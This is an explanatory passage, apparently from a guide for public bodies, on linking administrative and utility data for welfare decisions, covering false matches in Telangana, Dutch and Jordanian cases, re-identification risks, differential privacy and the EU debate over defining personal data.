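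By July 2022, the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 percent. Each card provides food for a family, so the number of people affected was larger. The approval rate does not measure how often the software matched people wrongly, because a cancellation could be wrong for other reasons, such as an outdated income figure. The rate also leaves out unprocessed applications and families who never applied, some of whom may have had a good case.

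Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology, told the investigators that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said departments had tested Samagra Vedika and found it very accurate. The government has said that the system attributes a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan added that the system's "efficiency" in filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84 to 95 percent, and that Al Jazeera had found a single genuine applicant who was excluded.

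The concern about wrongful payments has some basis. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* compared Telangana's pension list with a separate household survey, and 16 percent of the households were ineligible according to the survey. Another 19 percent did not appear in the survey, possibly because of fraud, absence on survey day or a missed match.

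But the 95 percent figure measures only the share of bad applications the system catches. A system could catch all of them and still refuse thousands of good ones. The claim about a single wrongly excluded applicant is also hard to reconcile with the 15,471 cards that the state approved after checking.

South First found in January 2024 that the state was using Samagra Vedika for new ration cards. Since then, it has become unclear how much the state still relies on the system for decisions. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that officials have visited homes to check new applications, including checking for vehicles. For a housing scheme, the state uses AI to link applicants' national identity numbers to several databases, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification*, though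 this may be a different system. Reddy (2026), in *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*, reports that in July 2026 the government was preparing to hand out 10.5 million new smart ration cards, but a more durable card does not help a family that the software has confused with another.

### What accuracy requires before a benefit stops

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. The GDPR does not apply to Telangana's welfare system, but Bismillah Bee's case helps show what the principle would require of a European city.

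Both source records in her case may have been correct. Her husband pulled a rickshaw, and a man with a similar name owned a car. The error arose only when the software linked the two records, so a city that checks each database separately would miss this kind of error. The city also has to be able to defend the link, because linking records makes a claim about a person.

How accurate a link must be depends on what it is used for. In statistics, analysts can adjust for some wrong links. False matches pair unrelated people, which tends to make real relationships in the data look weaker. Hu and Reiter correct for this by creating several plausible versions of the linked dataset and estimating which links in each are likely to be false. In their simulations, this worked well when the underlying relationship was strong, but when it was weak, the method needed some links already known to be right.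 Such corrections improve overall estimates, but they do not help a family that has lost its rice because of a wrong link.

Before a city stops or reduces a payment, accuracy therefore requires it to confirm the link with evidence the software did not use, not just recheck the same name and birth date. The office should also tell the recipient which record it matched to them and which database the record came from. Bismillah Bee could disprove the match only after a charity helped her get the car's registration number, and she should not have needed that help. The payment should continue while the recipient responds, because a right to correct the record afterwards comes too late for that month's rent. American matching rules have required payments to continue during this period since 1988.

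India's central government has since used a better sequence on a much larger scale. It matched ration lists with tax, vehicle and company records, flagged about 85.1 million people in 2024 and 2025, and sent their names to the states for field checks, according to The Free Press Journal's *States Eliminate 2.12 Crore Fake PDS Beneficiaries After Centre’s Data Audit*. The checks protect people only if officials do them before deleting anyone, and with 85 million names, officials will be tempted to skip them.

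When a check reveals a false match, the city has to remove the link from every file that received it. It also has to record that the two people are different, or the software will link their records again the next time it runs.

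## Adding maps, buildings and utility use

A city links infrastructure data to residents through their addresses, because a water main or an electricity meter has no name or birth date to match. Officials can then use the condition of a building or the size of a utility bill to infer a household's income, how many people belong to it, or whether anyone lives there. This evidence is much less direct than a wage on a tax record. Dutch investigators treated very low water use as grounds for suspicion, and Jordan's welfare agency may count high use against an applicant.

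### From an address to a meter

The first step is geocoding, in which software splits an address into street, number and town, looks it up in a reference list and returns its map coordinates. The city then finds the building at those coordinates and the meter or supply contract registered there.

Each step can fail. If the flat number is missing, forty households may share one point. If the point falls in the road, the software may match it to the nearest building, which could be the neighbour's. The utility contract may be in the landlord's name, and some blocks have a single water meter for all the households.

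Sankaran, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2017), in *Applying Machine Learning Methods to Enhance the Distribution of Social Services*, describe geocoding the addresses of benefit recipients for Mexico's social development ministry. Simple methods worked poorly because Mexican addresses often follow no standard format. Searching for the street within a known locality and using information about side streets worked best. The team judged each method by how often it placed an address in the correct part of the locality. This test is sensible for describing a neighbourhood, but a method that passes it can still put a family in the wrong house. The team had to leave out people with no locality on file, which cut the data from 18 million people to 7.4 million.

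Suppose the 30,000 registered residents of the invented city live in 12,000 households. If the software matches 97 percent of the households to the right building and 95 percent of those to the right meter, about 940 households are linked to someone else's meter or to none. Staff can estimate this error by comparing a sample of the links with the meter numbers on people's bills.

### Household measurements and area averages

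A meter reading describes one household, or at least one address, whereas an area average may not resemble any household in the area. The Mexican project assigned each household the census figures for its street block, such as the share of homes with electricity, and combined them with the household's benefit payments to predict which of six kinds of deprivation it faced. Location was useful for predicting poor housing and missing basic services, and payment history helped with the other kinds. This makes sense because neighbours often share services such as a water main, but they usually work for different employers.

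The GDPR's definition of personal data covers some of this information but not all of it:

| Data | Example | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Network map | The route of a water main | Usually not |
| Household measurement | A year's water use at one meter | Yes, if someone can link the address to its occupants |
| Building total | One meter for 40 flats | Usually not, but yes for a house with one household |
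| Area average | 40 percent of a block's households are poor | Usually not, unless the block is very small |
| Area average in a household's file | "Lives in a block where 40 percent are poor" | Yes |

Property records can be personal data even though they describe land and buildings. Belgium's finance ministry shares its property documentation with Flemish drinking-water companies under the *Begeleidend protocol inzake gegevensverwerking* (FOD Financiën, 2025), a written agreement made under the country's data protection act. The ministry's data protection officer had to give an opinion on the agreement and gave a favourable one.

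The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. A block average may start as a harmless published statistic, but it becomes information about a household once the city copies it into that household's file. The residents can then ask to see it, and the city has to justify using it. Before that, they have no such rights over the average, even if it influences how officials treat their street.

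### The Waterproof project

In 2005, Dutch agencies began using water consumption to check whether people on social assistance lived as they had declared. The Waterproof project covered 65 municipalities. According to the Hague District Court, it linked water companies' consumption figures to recipients' living details and to the "pollution units" that regional water boards use to charge for treating sewage. A person living alone pays for one unit and a larger household for three, so the units also indicate household size.

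The agencies were looking for extremely low use. As HIIG's *Siri's evil sister. When the Dutch public service steals your data* (2021) explains, they reasoned that someone who claims a single person's benefit but uses hardly any water may be living with a partner elsewhere, which would reduce the benefit. But the person may also have been in hospital, caring for a parent or showering at the gym to save money, or the meter could be faulty.

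In spring 2007, the Dutch data protection authority gave a negative judgment on the way the Waterproof project had linked files in the province of Noord-Holland, according to *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2007), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid. In November, the authority and the agencies agreed that future links should be based on risk profiles, which could show why a link was necessary. This remedy suggests that the agencies had compared recipients' water use without first establishing that low use was a good enough sign of fraud to justify the comparison.

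Most of these profiles did not exist yet. In the meantime, the agencies would link encrypted records inside a "black box", and only people in the risk group would become identifiable again. The encryption hid the other recipients' names, as SyRI's codes later did, but it was not evidence that low water use indicated fraud. The "trusted third party" that ran the black box was not independent, because it was the social security investigation service, which belonged to the steering group for the anti-fraud teams. The black box project ended in 2010.

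The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still had concerns after Waterproof. In its *Sectorbeeld Overheid* (2024), it found that some municipalities still set data protection aside too easily when fighting crime, and that ministries do not routinely think through the privacy risks of new laws.

### Consumption in Jordan's cash-transfer formula

Jordan's main cash-transfer programme, Takaful, asks applicants for their electricity and water meter numbers, which avoids the guesswork of geocoding. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, combines the application with data from 37 government agencies and removes households that don't meet basic requirements, such as having a Jordanian head. It then ranks the rest using 57 indicators and pays those it considers most vulnerable, as far as the budget allows. In 2022 it paid 120,000 households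 between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

Human Rights Watch objects that the formula may treat a household as less vulnerable the more water and electricity it uses. Poverty can itself cause high electricity use, as The Intercept (2023) reported. New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ, 2024) gives a likely reason, citing a 2020 survey in which almost 75 percent of low- to middle-income households lived in apartments with poor thermal insulation. A family in such an apartment may pay more for heating than a richer family in a modern one, and its high bill then makes it look better off than it is.

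The survey does not show how often this happens. Richer households may still use more electricity on average. If so, the indicator could improve the ranking overall while misjudging many families in draughty flats.

The National Aid Fund replied that its indicators measure "multi-dimensional poverty" and that none of them would exclude a household on its own, with two exceptions: owning a car less than five years old and owning a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. But when the budget covers only some of the households on a ranked list, any indicator, including utility use, can move a household near the cut-off below it.

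The World Bank, which finances the programme, called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. That could be true of the programme as a whole even if this indicator does more harm than good. Outsiders cannot check the indicator's effect because the fund declined to disclose the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal purposes and "constantly changing". Human Rights Watch cannot estimate an error rate from its 70 interviews because they were not a random sample. It wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits, such as payments for all children, but it also asks the government to publish how many eligible families the formula wrongly excludes. That figure would help both sides of the argument, especially if the government compared it with the figure the formula produces without utility data.

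### Late water bills in South Bend

South Bend, Indiana, has focused more on whether people pay for their water than on how much they use. *Cities are looking at data differently to fight homelessness* (Wray, 2023) describes a plan to combine unpaid utility bills with records of evictions, foreclosures and building-code enforcement. The city and a research institute at the University of Notre Dame wanted to predict which households were at risk of losing their homes. Denise Riedl, the city's chief innovation officer, hoped to offer support before households were evicted.

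A related project aimed to find the stage of water arrears at which help is most useful. The city had traditionally seen a late bill as a revenue matter, but Riedl called it a sign that someone may be starting to have money trouble. She wanted staff to treat the water shutoff process as a "service intervention point".

Arrears suit this purpose better than consumption because a missed payment is often a problem in itself, while a low reading has to be interpreted. But arrears data will never include tenants whose landlords pay for the water. Court records also miss informal evictions, so staff on the city's non-emergency phone line can note cases they suspect, though a call handler's suspicion then becomes part of a household's record.

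Riedl hoped to have a prototype running by the end of 2023, but this plan does not show that the predictions are accurate or that they prevent evictions. A city considering a similar model should first try offering help in every arrears letter, which requires no eviction or code-enforcement data. The model's extra intrusion is justified only if it helps the city reach people whom the letter does not. Code-enforcement records also need particular care, because the city may order tenants out of an unsafe building.

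### Predicting neighbourhood income in São Paulo

Other projects estimate an area's income without using any household's records. Brazil normally holds a census only once a decade, so its income maps become badly outdated. In *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income*, Kinney, Workman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the businesses and institutions listed on Google Maps could help update São Paulo's maps.

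The municipality has 26,625 census sectors, averaging about 430 residents each. For each sector, the researchers collected up to 60 places within two kilometres of its centre and counted the places of each type. They then trained models to predict the average income of the sector's heads of household, as recorded in the 2022 census. Churches and bars were more common in poorer areas, and doctors, dentists and car parks in richer ones.

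Neighbouring sectors share many shops, which can make a model look better than it is if the test sectors lie next to the training sectors. To prevent this, the researchers tested the models on 3,550 sectors in two stripes across the city and left all sectors within three kilometres of them out of the training data.

The five best models had an R² of 0.62 to 0.65 on the test sectors. R² compares a model's errors with those from simply guessing the average for every sector:

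R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A value of 0 means the model does no better than that guess, and 1 means it makes no errors. The models therefore explained nearly two-thirds of the variation in income between sectors, measured on a logarithmic scale so that errors count in proportion to income. But the best model's estimate for a sector was still off by 39 percent on average. It overestimated income in the poorest sectors and underestimated it in the richest. Its errors also clustered geographically, so a planner who relied on it could underestimate the needs of an entire poor district.

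An R² of 0.65 for sectors does not measure how well the model would predict one household's income. For example, two sectors could both average 3,000 reais a month per household. In the first, every household earns 3,000, and in the second, half earn 1,000 and half earn 5,000. A model that predicted sector averages perfectly would give 3,000 for both, which would be right for every household in the first sector and wrong by 2,000 for every household in the second.

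Household income varies both between sectors and within them, and the model can explain only the variation between sectors. If half of the total variation lay between sectors, an R² of 0.65 for sectors would mean that the model explains only about a third of the variation among households. The study does not report the actual split.

An earlier study in Rwanda, included in the review by Kinney and colleagues, illustrates the gap. Its wealth estimates, based on mobile phone records, had a correlation of 0.92 with survey figures for districts but only 0.68 for individuals. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimates explain about 85 percent of the variation in wealth among districts and 46 percent among individuals. The drop is large, although the two comparisons used different surveys and are not strictly equivalent.

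Brazil's social registry contains only families that outreach workers have found. Kinney and colleagues propose using an independent income map to identify areas where the registry is probably missing people. This use suits the method because the city can then send outreach workers to ask families there about their circumstances, instead of inferring them from the number of bars nearby.

### From a block to a household

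Suppose 20 of the 50 households in one block of the invented city are poor, or 40 percent. If an official labels every household in the block "poor", the label is wrong for 30 of them. Labelling none of them poor would be wrong for only 20, but it would overlook everyone who needs help. The 40 percent figure can be accurate, but the official can't use it to identify which 20 households are poor. An official who labels individual households based on the block's poverty rate commits the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group.

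Selecting people by area also misses poor households in other areas. Suppose the invented city has 80,000 households in 1,600 blocks of 50, and 10,000 of the households are poor. In 150 of the blocks, 40 percent of households are poor. If the city sends subsidy letters to every household in only those blocks, 3,000 of the 7,500 letters reach poor households. The other 7,000 poor households get no letter because they live in blocks that look better off.

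For use A, the 4,500 unnecessary letters do little harm, and the invented city can miss fewer households by writing to more blocks. For use B, it would be unfair to add points to the risk score of everyone in a block, because this penalises households for their neighbours' poverty, and poverty is not evidence of fraud anyway. If the city keeps an area figure in a household's file, it should record it as "40 percent of this block", never as "poor", so that the next official can see that nobody has assessed the household itself.

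### Harm to whole neighbourhoods

A map of poverty or suspected fraud can damage an area's reputation even if it names no one. Employers and lenders may hold an address in a "problem district" against an applicant. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, notes that SyRI's neighbourhood projects carried this risk of stigma. The Dutch minister defended the neighbourhood approach, saying that it was meant to improve living conditions and that the teams also offered care to people who avoided seeking it. These aims are worthwhile, but residents may turn away a care worker who arrives with a fraud inspector.

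Dutch agencies can still choose a neighbourhood as the target of a joint project. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), a review for the social affairs ministry, examined four projects in detail and found that the agencies paid considerable attention to privacy but had recorded too few measures against discrimination. They were least aware of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group. Selecting by postcode can easily have this effect where people of one origin live close together. Encrypting names does not prevent it, because the discrimination comes from the choice of area.

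People in informal settlements, which are built without permits or secure rights to the land, face greater risks from being mapped. Engineers can use a map of homes without a legal water connection to decide where to lay pipes, but a landowner or demolition department could use it to target the same homes for eviction or demolition. Leaving the settlement off the map can also harm residents, because the city may then plan no services for it. The Google Maps data may similarly miss street markets and other informal trade.

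A city can often plan a pipe using the settlement's outline and an estimated number of homes, without mapping each building. It should ask residents' representatives before collecting anything more precise. It should not promise that the map will never lead to evictions unless the law prevents other agencies from obtaining it.

Network maps also create a security risk. The Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament in *Waterbeleid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026) that vital water infrastructure needs stronger digital and physical protection. A detailed plan of pumping stations and valves would help a saboteur, and each copy held by another office gives an intruder another place to find it. A welfare department needs to know at most whether an address has a connection, and the utility can tell it that without sharing the map.

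### Choosing the resolution and the layers

Resolution is how finely the data divide space and time, and a layer is one kind of information on the map, such as buildings or pipes. A coarser resolution usually reveals less about people but makes conclusions about a single household less reliable. The city should therefore match the level of detail to the decision it has to make. Block totals are enough to choose where to lay a pipe, but a decision about one family requires facts about that family.

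| Risk | Resolution | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a household | Facts confirmed for that household; area figures marked as averages | Arrears or connection status in preference to consumption |
| Exposure of life at home | A yes-or-no answer or an annual total; no hourly readings, which show when a home is empty | No meter data where the registry already answers the question |
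| Stigma | Large districts on public maps; blocks only for the planners who need them | Missing services, not poverty or fraud scores |
| Eviction | One outline and an estimated total for each settlement | No building points, land titles or unauthorised connections |
| Attacks on the network | One connection status per address | No pipe routes, valves or pumping stations |

Maps of large districts can hide small pockets of poverty, so planners may need finer maps than the public sees. The city should keep those finer maps away from the fraud unit, which would otherwise use them to look for fraud in the blocks where the city is looking for unmet need.

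For use A, the invented city can send outreach workers to areas where few eligible people seem to have registered, and ask the energy companies only whether a given address has a contract. It has already dropped utility data from use B, so its fraud unit needs none of these layers.

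## Measuring and reducing the risk of re-identification

Removing names and addresses from a linked dataset does not make it anonymous. Someone who knows a few facts about a neighbour, or who holds another file about the same people, may still work out which record belongs to whom. This is called re-identification. Linking raises the risk because each source adds facts that someone outside the office may already know.

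### Singling out, linkage and inference

In 2014, the EU's data protection authorities described three ways a dataset without names can expose people. Singling out means isolating one person's record, even without learning whose it is. Linkage means connecting two records about the same person. Inference means deducing something about a person from the rest of the data, sometimes without finding their record at all.

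If a file contains only one man of 91 in a district, anyone who opens it can single him out. A neighbour who knows his age can link the record to him and read his income. If the file also shows that everyone over 85 in the district receives a care allowance, the neighbour can infer that a woman of 88 living there receives one, even if several records could be hers.

The best-known case of re-identification by linking records dates from the 1990s, when Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without names but with birth dates, sex and postcodes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for $20 and used it to find the hospital record of the governor, William Weld. Six people on the roll, including Weld, had his birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postcode. Birth date, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers,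 which are attributes that do not identify anyone on their own but may do so in combination.

### How each source adds to the risk

The invented city could make a file that lists each of its 200,000 residents by birth year (80 values), sex (2), area (200), household size (5) and income band (10). These fields allow 1.6 million combinations. If residents were spread evenly over them, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's combination would be about e^(−n/c), where n is the number of people and c the number of combinations. For this file, the chance is e^(−0.125), or 88 percent.

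| Fields in the file | Combinations | Average people per combination | Share who are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year and sex | 160 | 1,250 | Practically none |
| Plus area | 32,000 | 6.25 | 0.2% |
| Plus household size | 160,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Plus income band | 1,600,000 | 0.125 | 88% |

Adding the income band raises the number of unique residents from about 57,000 to about 176,000, even though the band only places people in one of ten groups.

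Real residents are not spread evenly, which can lower or raise the risk. At least 60,000 people in the invented city have no income record and would share one band, which alone lowers the unique share from 88 to about 84 percent. But with only birth year, sex and area, an even spread leaves almost nobody unique, while a real student quarter may have a single resident aged 80. The city therefore has to measure the true share, which staff can do in minutes by grouping the rows by their quasi-identifiers and counting how many groups have one member, two members and so on.

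The result depends on whom the file covers. If the invented city shared only the records of the 30,000 people in its social registry, about 98 percent would be unique within the file, assuming the same even spread, but only 88 percent would be unique in the whole city. Those who are unique in the file but not in the city share their details with someone outside the registry, so a stranger could not be sure of having found the right person. A neighbour who knows that the person receives benefits could be sure, because the match must then be someone in the registry.

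A count also does not measure what an outsider knows. The city can test this by asking a colleague who did not prepare the file to find a few volunteers' records in it, using only social media and public registers.

### k-anonymity and its failures

A file is k-anonymous, a standard introduced by Sweeney, if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Offices usually meet the standard by making the fields coarser and deleting the records that still match too few others. The invented city could use five-year age bands, 20 districts and four income bands. Together with sex and household size, these allow 12,800 combinations, with about 16 people in each on average.

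Some groups would still be too small. If 3,000 people were in groups of fewer than five, the city could delete their records and lose only 1.5 percent of the total. But these people would include very old residents and large families with unusual incomes, and a subsidy programme planned without their data might overlook their needs.

k-anonymity also has weaknesses that a larger k does not reliably cure:

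- Everyone in a group may share the sensitive fact. If all five women aged 60 to 64 in a group have energy debts, a neighbour learns that each of them does.
- Two releases can undo each other. One file may place a man in a group whose members receive a housing, disability or child benefit, and another in a group whose members receive a disability benefit, a pension or a study grant. If he receives only one benefit, it must be for disability.
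- Someone has to decide which fields are quasi-identifiers, and an attacker may know others.

Two stricter versions address the first weakness. l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different sensitive values, and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to resemble the mix in the whole file. Neither helps much if the office has misjudged what outsiders know.

### Recent attack results

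In *CVPL* (February 2026), Khvatov and Neyman measured how much that misjudgement can matter. They simulated 10,000 records of customers' contacts with marketing campaigns, protected them in 19 ways and tried to link the protected records to the originals. Their method sorts the records into blocks by quasi-identifiers. Within each block, it turns the other attributes into numbers and gives each pair of records a similarity score, s, between 0 and 1.

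An original record x counts as linkable if its block contains at least one protected record y with s(x, y) ≥ τ. The threshold τ represents how strict the attacker is, and the linkage rate is the share of original records that are linkable. Files that satisfied k-anonymity could still have a high linkage rate. Patterns of behaviour outside the quasi-identifiers accounted for 60.4 percent of the risk that the method detected. In a welfare file, the dates of payments or the monthly pattern of energy use might create a similar risk.

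A record counts as linkable if it has a plausible match, even if that match is wrong. Khvatov and Neyman also tried Fellegi and Sunter's method, which agencies use to match databases. It linked 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of its links were correct. The main measure also assumes the worst case, in which an attacker already has the original data. A city should therefore report the share of correct links as well, or it will greatly overstate how many people someone could identify. Wrong links still matter, because a landlord who mistakes someone in a list of debtors for his tenant may treat her as a debtor.

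The percentages come from simulated marketing data, so they are a poor guide to the risk in any real registry. The method is more useful as a test, because a city has the original records and can run the attack on its own data before sharing any. Searching more blocks can only raise the linkage rate, so a test that staff stop early still gives a minimum for that rate.

Free text now poses a greater risk than it did a few years ago. In February 2026, Simon Lermen and colleagues used large language models to link people's online accounts by what they had written. A model extracted identifying details from the text, a search found similar profiles, and a model compared the best candidates. In one test, they matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Across the tests, the method found up to 68 percent of the true matches with 90 percent of its proposed matches correct, while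 the best method without language models found almost none.

People who post online often write a lot about themselves, so the success rate for welfare files could be quite different. But a caseworker's note that a man lost his job at a bakery and has a sister abroad contains the same kind of clues. A city should leave such notes out of any file it shares, since removing names no longer protects people much.

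### Publishing totals

A city can publish only totals instead of individual records, but small totals can still expose people. Statistical offices therefore often withhold any total below a threshold such as five.

Suppression fails if readers can calculate the hidden number. Suppose three areas of a district in the invented city have 21, 23 and 3 households without an electricity contract. If the city hides the 3 but publishes the district total of 47, anyone can recover the 3 by subtracting the other two figures. The city must also hide the total or a second area's figure. Readers can also subtract across tables. If one table counts all benefit recipients in an area and another counts those under 65, the difference may correspond to a single pensioner.

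Large cells can also reveal too much. If a table shows that all 40 households in a building are behind on their water bills, it has exposed every one of them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person or household. The office adds random noise to the results, using a method M that satisfies this condition:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

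D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one household, and S is any set of possible results. The condition means that adding or removing one household can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

For a simple count, the office can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. In the area of the invented city where 3 households have no electricity contract, setting ε = 1 keeps the noise between −3 and +3 about 95 percent of the time, so the published figure will usually be between 0 and 6. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance that a particular household was in the count could become at most 73 percent sure either way after seeing the result. With ε = 0.1, that limit falls to about 52 percent, but the 95 percent range of the noise widens to between −30 and +30, which makes a count of 3 useless. For a citywide count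 of 3,000, noise in that range is an error of at most 1 percent.

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows. But the guarantee weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. If a city publishes ten tables about the same households with ε = 1 for each, the total can reach 10. A single record could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. One office therefore has to set a maximum total ε for all publications and track how much each one uses.

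Differential privacy suits maps and statistics for planners. It cannot protect the records behind a subsidy letter or a fraud check, because those uses depend on one household's actual data. It also doesn't stop someone from inferring facts about a person from a general pattern. If nearly every home in a settlement lacks a legal connection, an accurate total reveals this about each resident, even if that resident's record was not in the data.

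### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. No row is supposed to describe an actual person, but some risk remains because a model can memorise the records of unusual people and reproduce them almost exactly. Khvatov and Neyman cite earlier research in which attackers could tell whether a particular person's record had been used to train the generator. In a registry of benefit recipients, that alone reveals that the person receives a benefit.

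A city can train the generator with differential privacy, which limits this leakage but distorts rare cases. Synthetic records are safest for testing software, where a wrong pattern does little harm. They may also be good enough for some audits. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's fraud model ran their experiments on both real and synthetic records. Where the results agreed, they based their findings on the real records. Someone with access to the real data still has to make that comparison.

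### Real records behind Rotterdam's charts

Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years trying to obtain such a system from dozens of cities. Only Rotterdam provided the code and the trained model, but it withheld the training data on privacy grounds. Instead, it sent a web page with a histogram for each variable, such as the number of days people had lived at their address.

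A histogram shows only how many people fall into each range, but the journalists found real rows from the training data in the page's source code. The city confirmed the mistake, said that it "should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. But the model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, marital status and caseworkers' assessments. Twenty yes-or-no variables can produce more than a million combinations, so almost every row was probably unique. A former partner or colleague might have recognised someone from a few of these details.

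Lighthouse Reports moved the data to a secure location, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. It decided to use the data to test the model and to delete the data after publication, relying on the journalism exemptions in European data protection law. Rotterdam was fortunate that the file went to journalists who took these precautions, because anyone could have copied the rows if the city had published the same charts on its website.

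The city was right about what to disclose, but the software added data to the file that staff could not see. Spreadsheets and interactive maps can also do this, for instance when a summary table keeps a hidden copy of the underlying records. Staff should calculate the totals first and build the chart from those alone, or send the chart as a plain image. Someone else should then open the file in a text editor before it leaves the office. An unexpectedly large file is a warning sign, because a few hundred totals take up very little space.

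### When coded records are personal data

Coded records remain personal data for a city that keeps the key. Whether they are also personal data for a recipient without the key was long disputed.

The leading case arose after the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) wound up Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, in 2017 and invited its shareholders and creditors to comment. The SRB passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could trace to a person. It had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, and several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions.

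In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that they may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when the data are collected, and depends on whether the body collecting them can identify those people. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

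Privacy World adds that the sender still needs a legal basis, but that a purely theoretical risk of identification should weigh in favour of sharing, particularly where the sender relies on legitimate interests. This argument helps companies more than cities, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the judgment. Under the draft, a controller should define which people and organisations must not be able to attribute the records to anyone, then design the safeguards around that group. The Board was still working on the final version in early 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

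### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a broad version of the court's reasoning into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal's explanatory text appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Information would not be personal data for a body that had no means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the person. If that body passed it to someone who did have such means, the information would become personal data only for the recipient. A separate provision, Article 41a, would have let the Commission help decide by regulation when coded data stop being personal.

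There is a reasonable case for the idea, because a researcher who cannot tell whose record is whose cannot easily answer a person's request to see their data, and imposing every duty on that researcher may protect nobody. But under the Commission's wording, a firm with coded welfare records could have passed them on without any GDPR duties of its own, and the next recipient would have had to decide whether it could identify anyone.

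The Board and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. They wanted the definition to state what personal data is, instead of what it is not, and argued that the Commission should not decide how far data protection law extends. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data." *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, points out that one dataset often passes through several organisations. Each could reach a different conclusion about whether the GDPR applied, and would have to reconsider whenever someone combined the data with another source. Linked welfare records are a good example.

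The member states' governments sided with the critics in their position of 21 October 2026, which drops the new definition and Article 41a but adds an article on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on an earlier draft from April, explains the reasoning. The new article would move existing guidance on identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. The Board would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. That opinion would not directly bind cities or national authorities, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

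*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreement as containing "a relative definition of personal data", whereas *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) says the definition is outwardly unchanged. Both can be right, because the court has already interpreted the existing wording to mean that whether data is personal depends partly on who holds it.

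The compromise has critics on both sides. EDRi feared that even the February draft's explanatory text would encourage organisations to treat coded data as outside the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the authorities have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemption narrowly. The Board has an interest in a broad definition, since the definition determines how much the authorities supervise. The Board is still a better choice than the Commission, because the authorities are independent and the courts can correct them.

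None of this is law yet. *«Απλούστευση» με τίμημα τα δικαιώματά μας* (2026), by the Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, reported in early November that the file was moving to the European Parliament. Rudl expects the Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, according to Rijo, so the Commission's definition could still return in some form.

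### Sending coded records to a contractor

The invented city wants a firm to analyse which kinds of household miss out on the energy subsidy. It replaces the names with codes, keeps the key and sends the firm the records.

The city has the same duties under either the court's ruling or the governments' position. Because it can identify the people in the records, it still needs a legal basis and an impact assessment that covers the transfer, and it must notify residents unless a law exempts it. The firm is a processor, so the city also needs a written contract with it, and should insist on one even if the firm argues that the records are anonymous to it.

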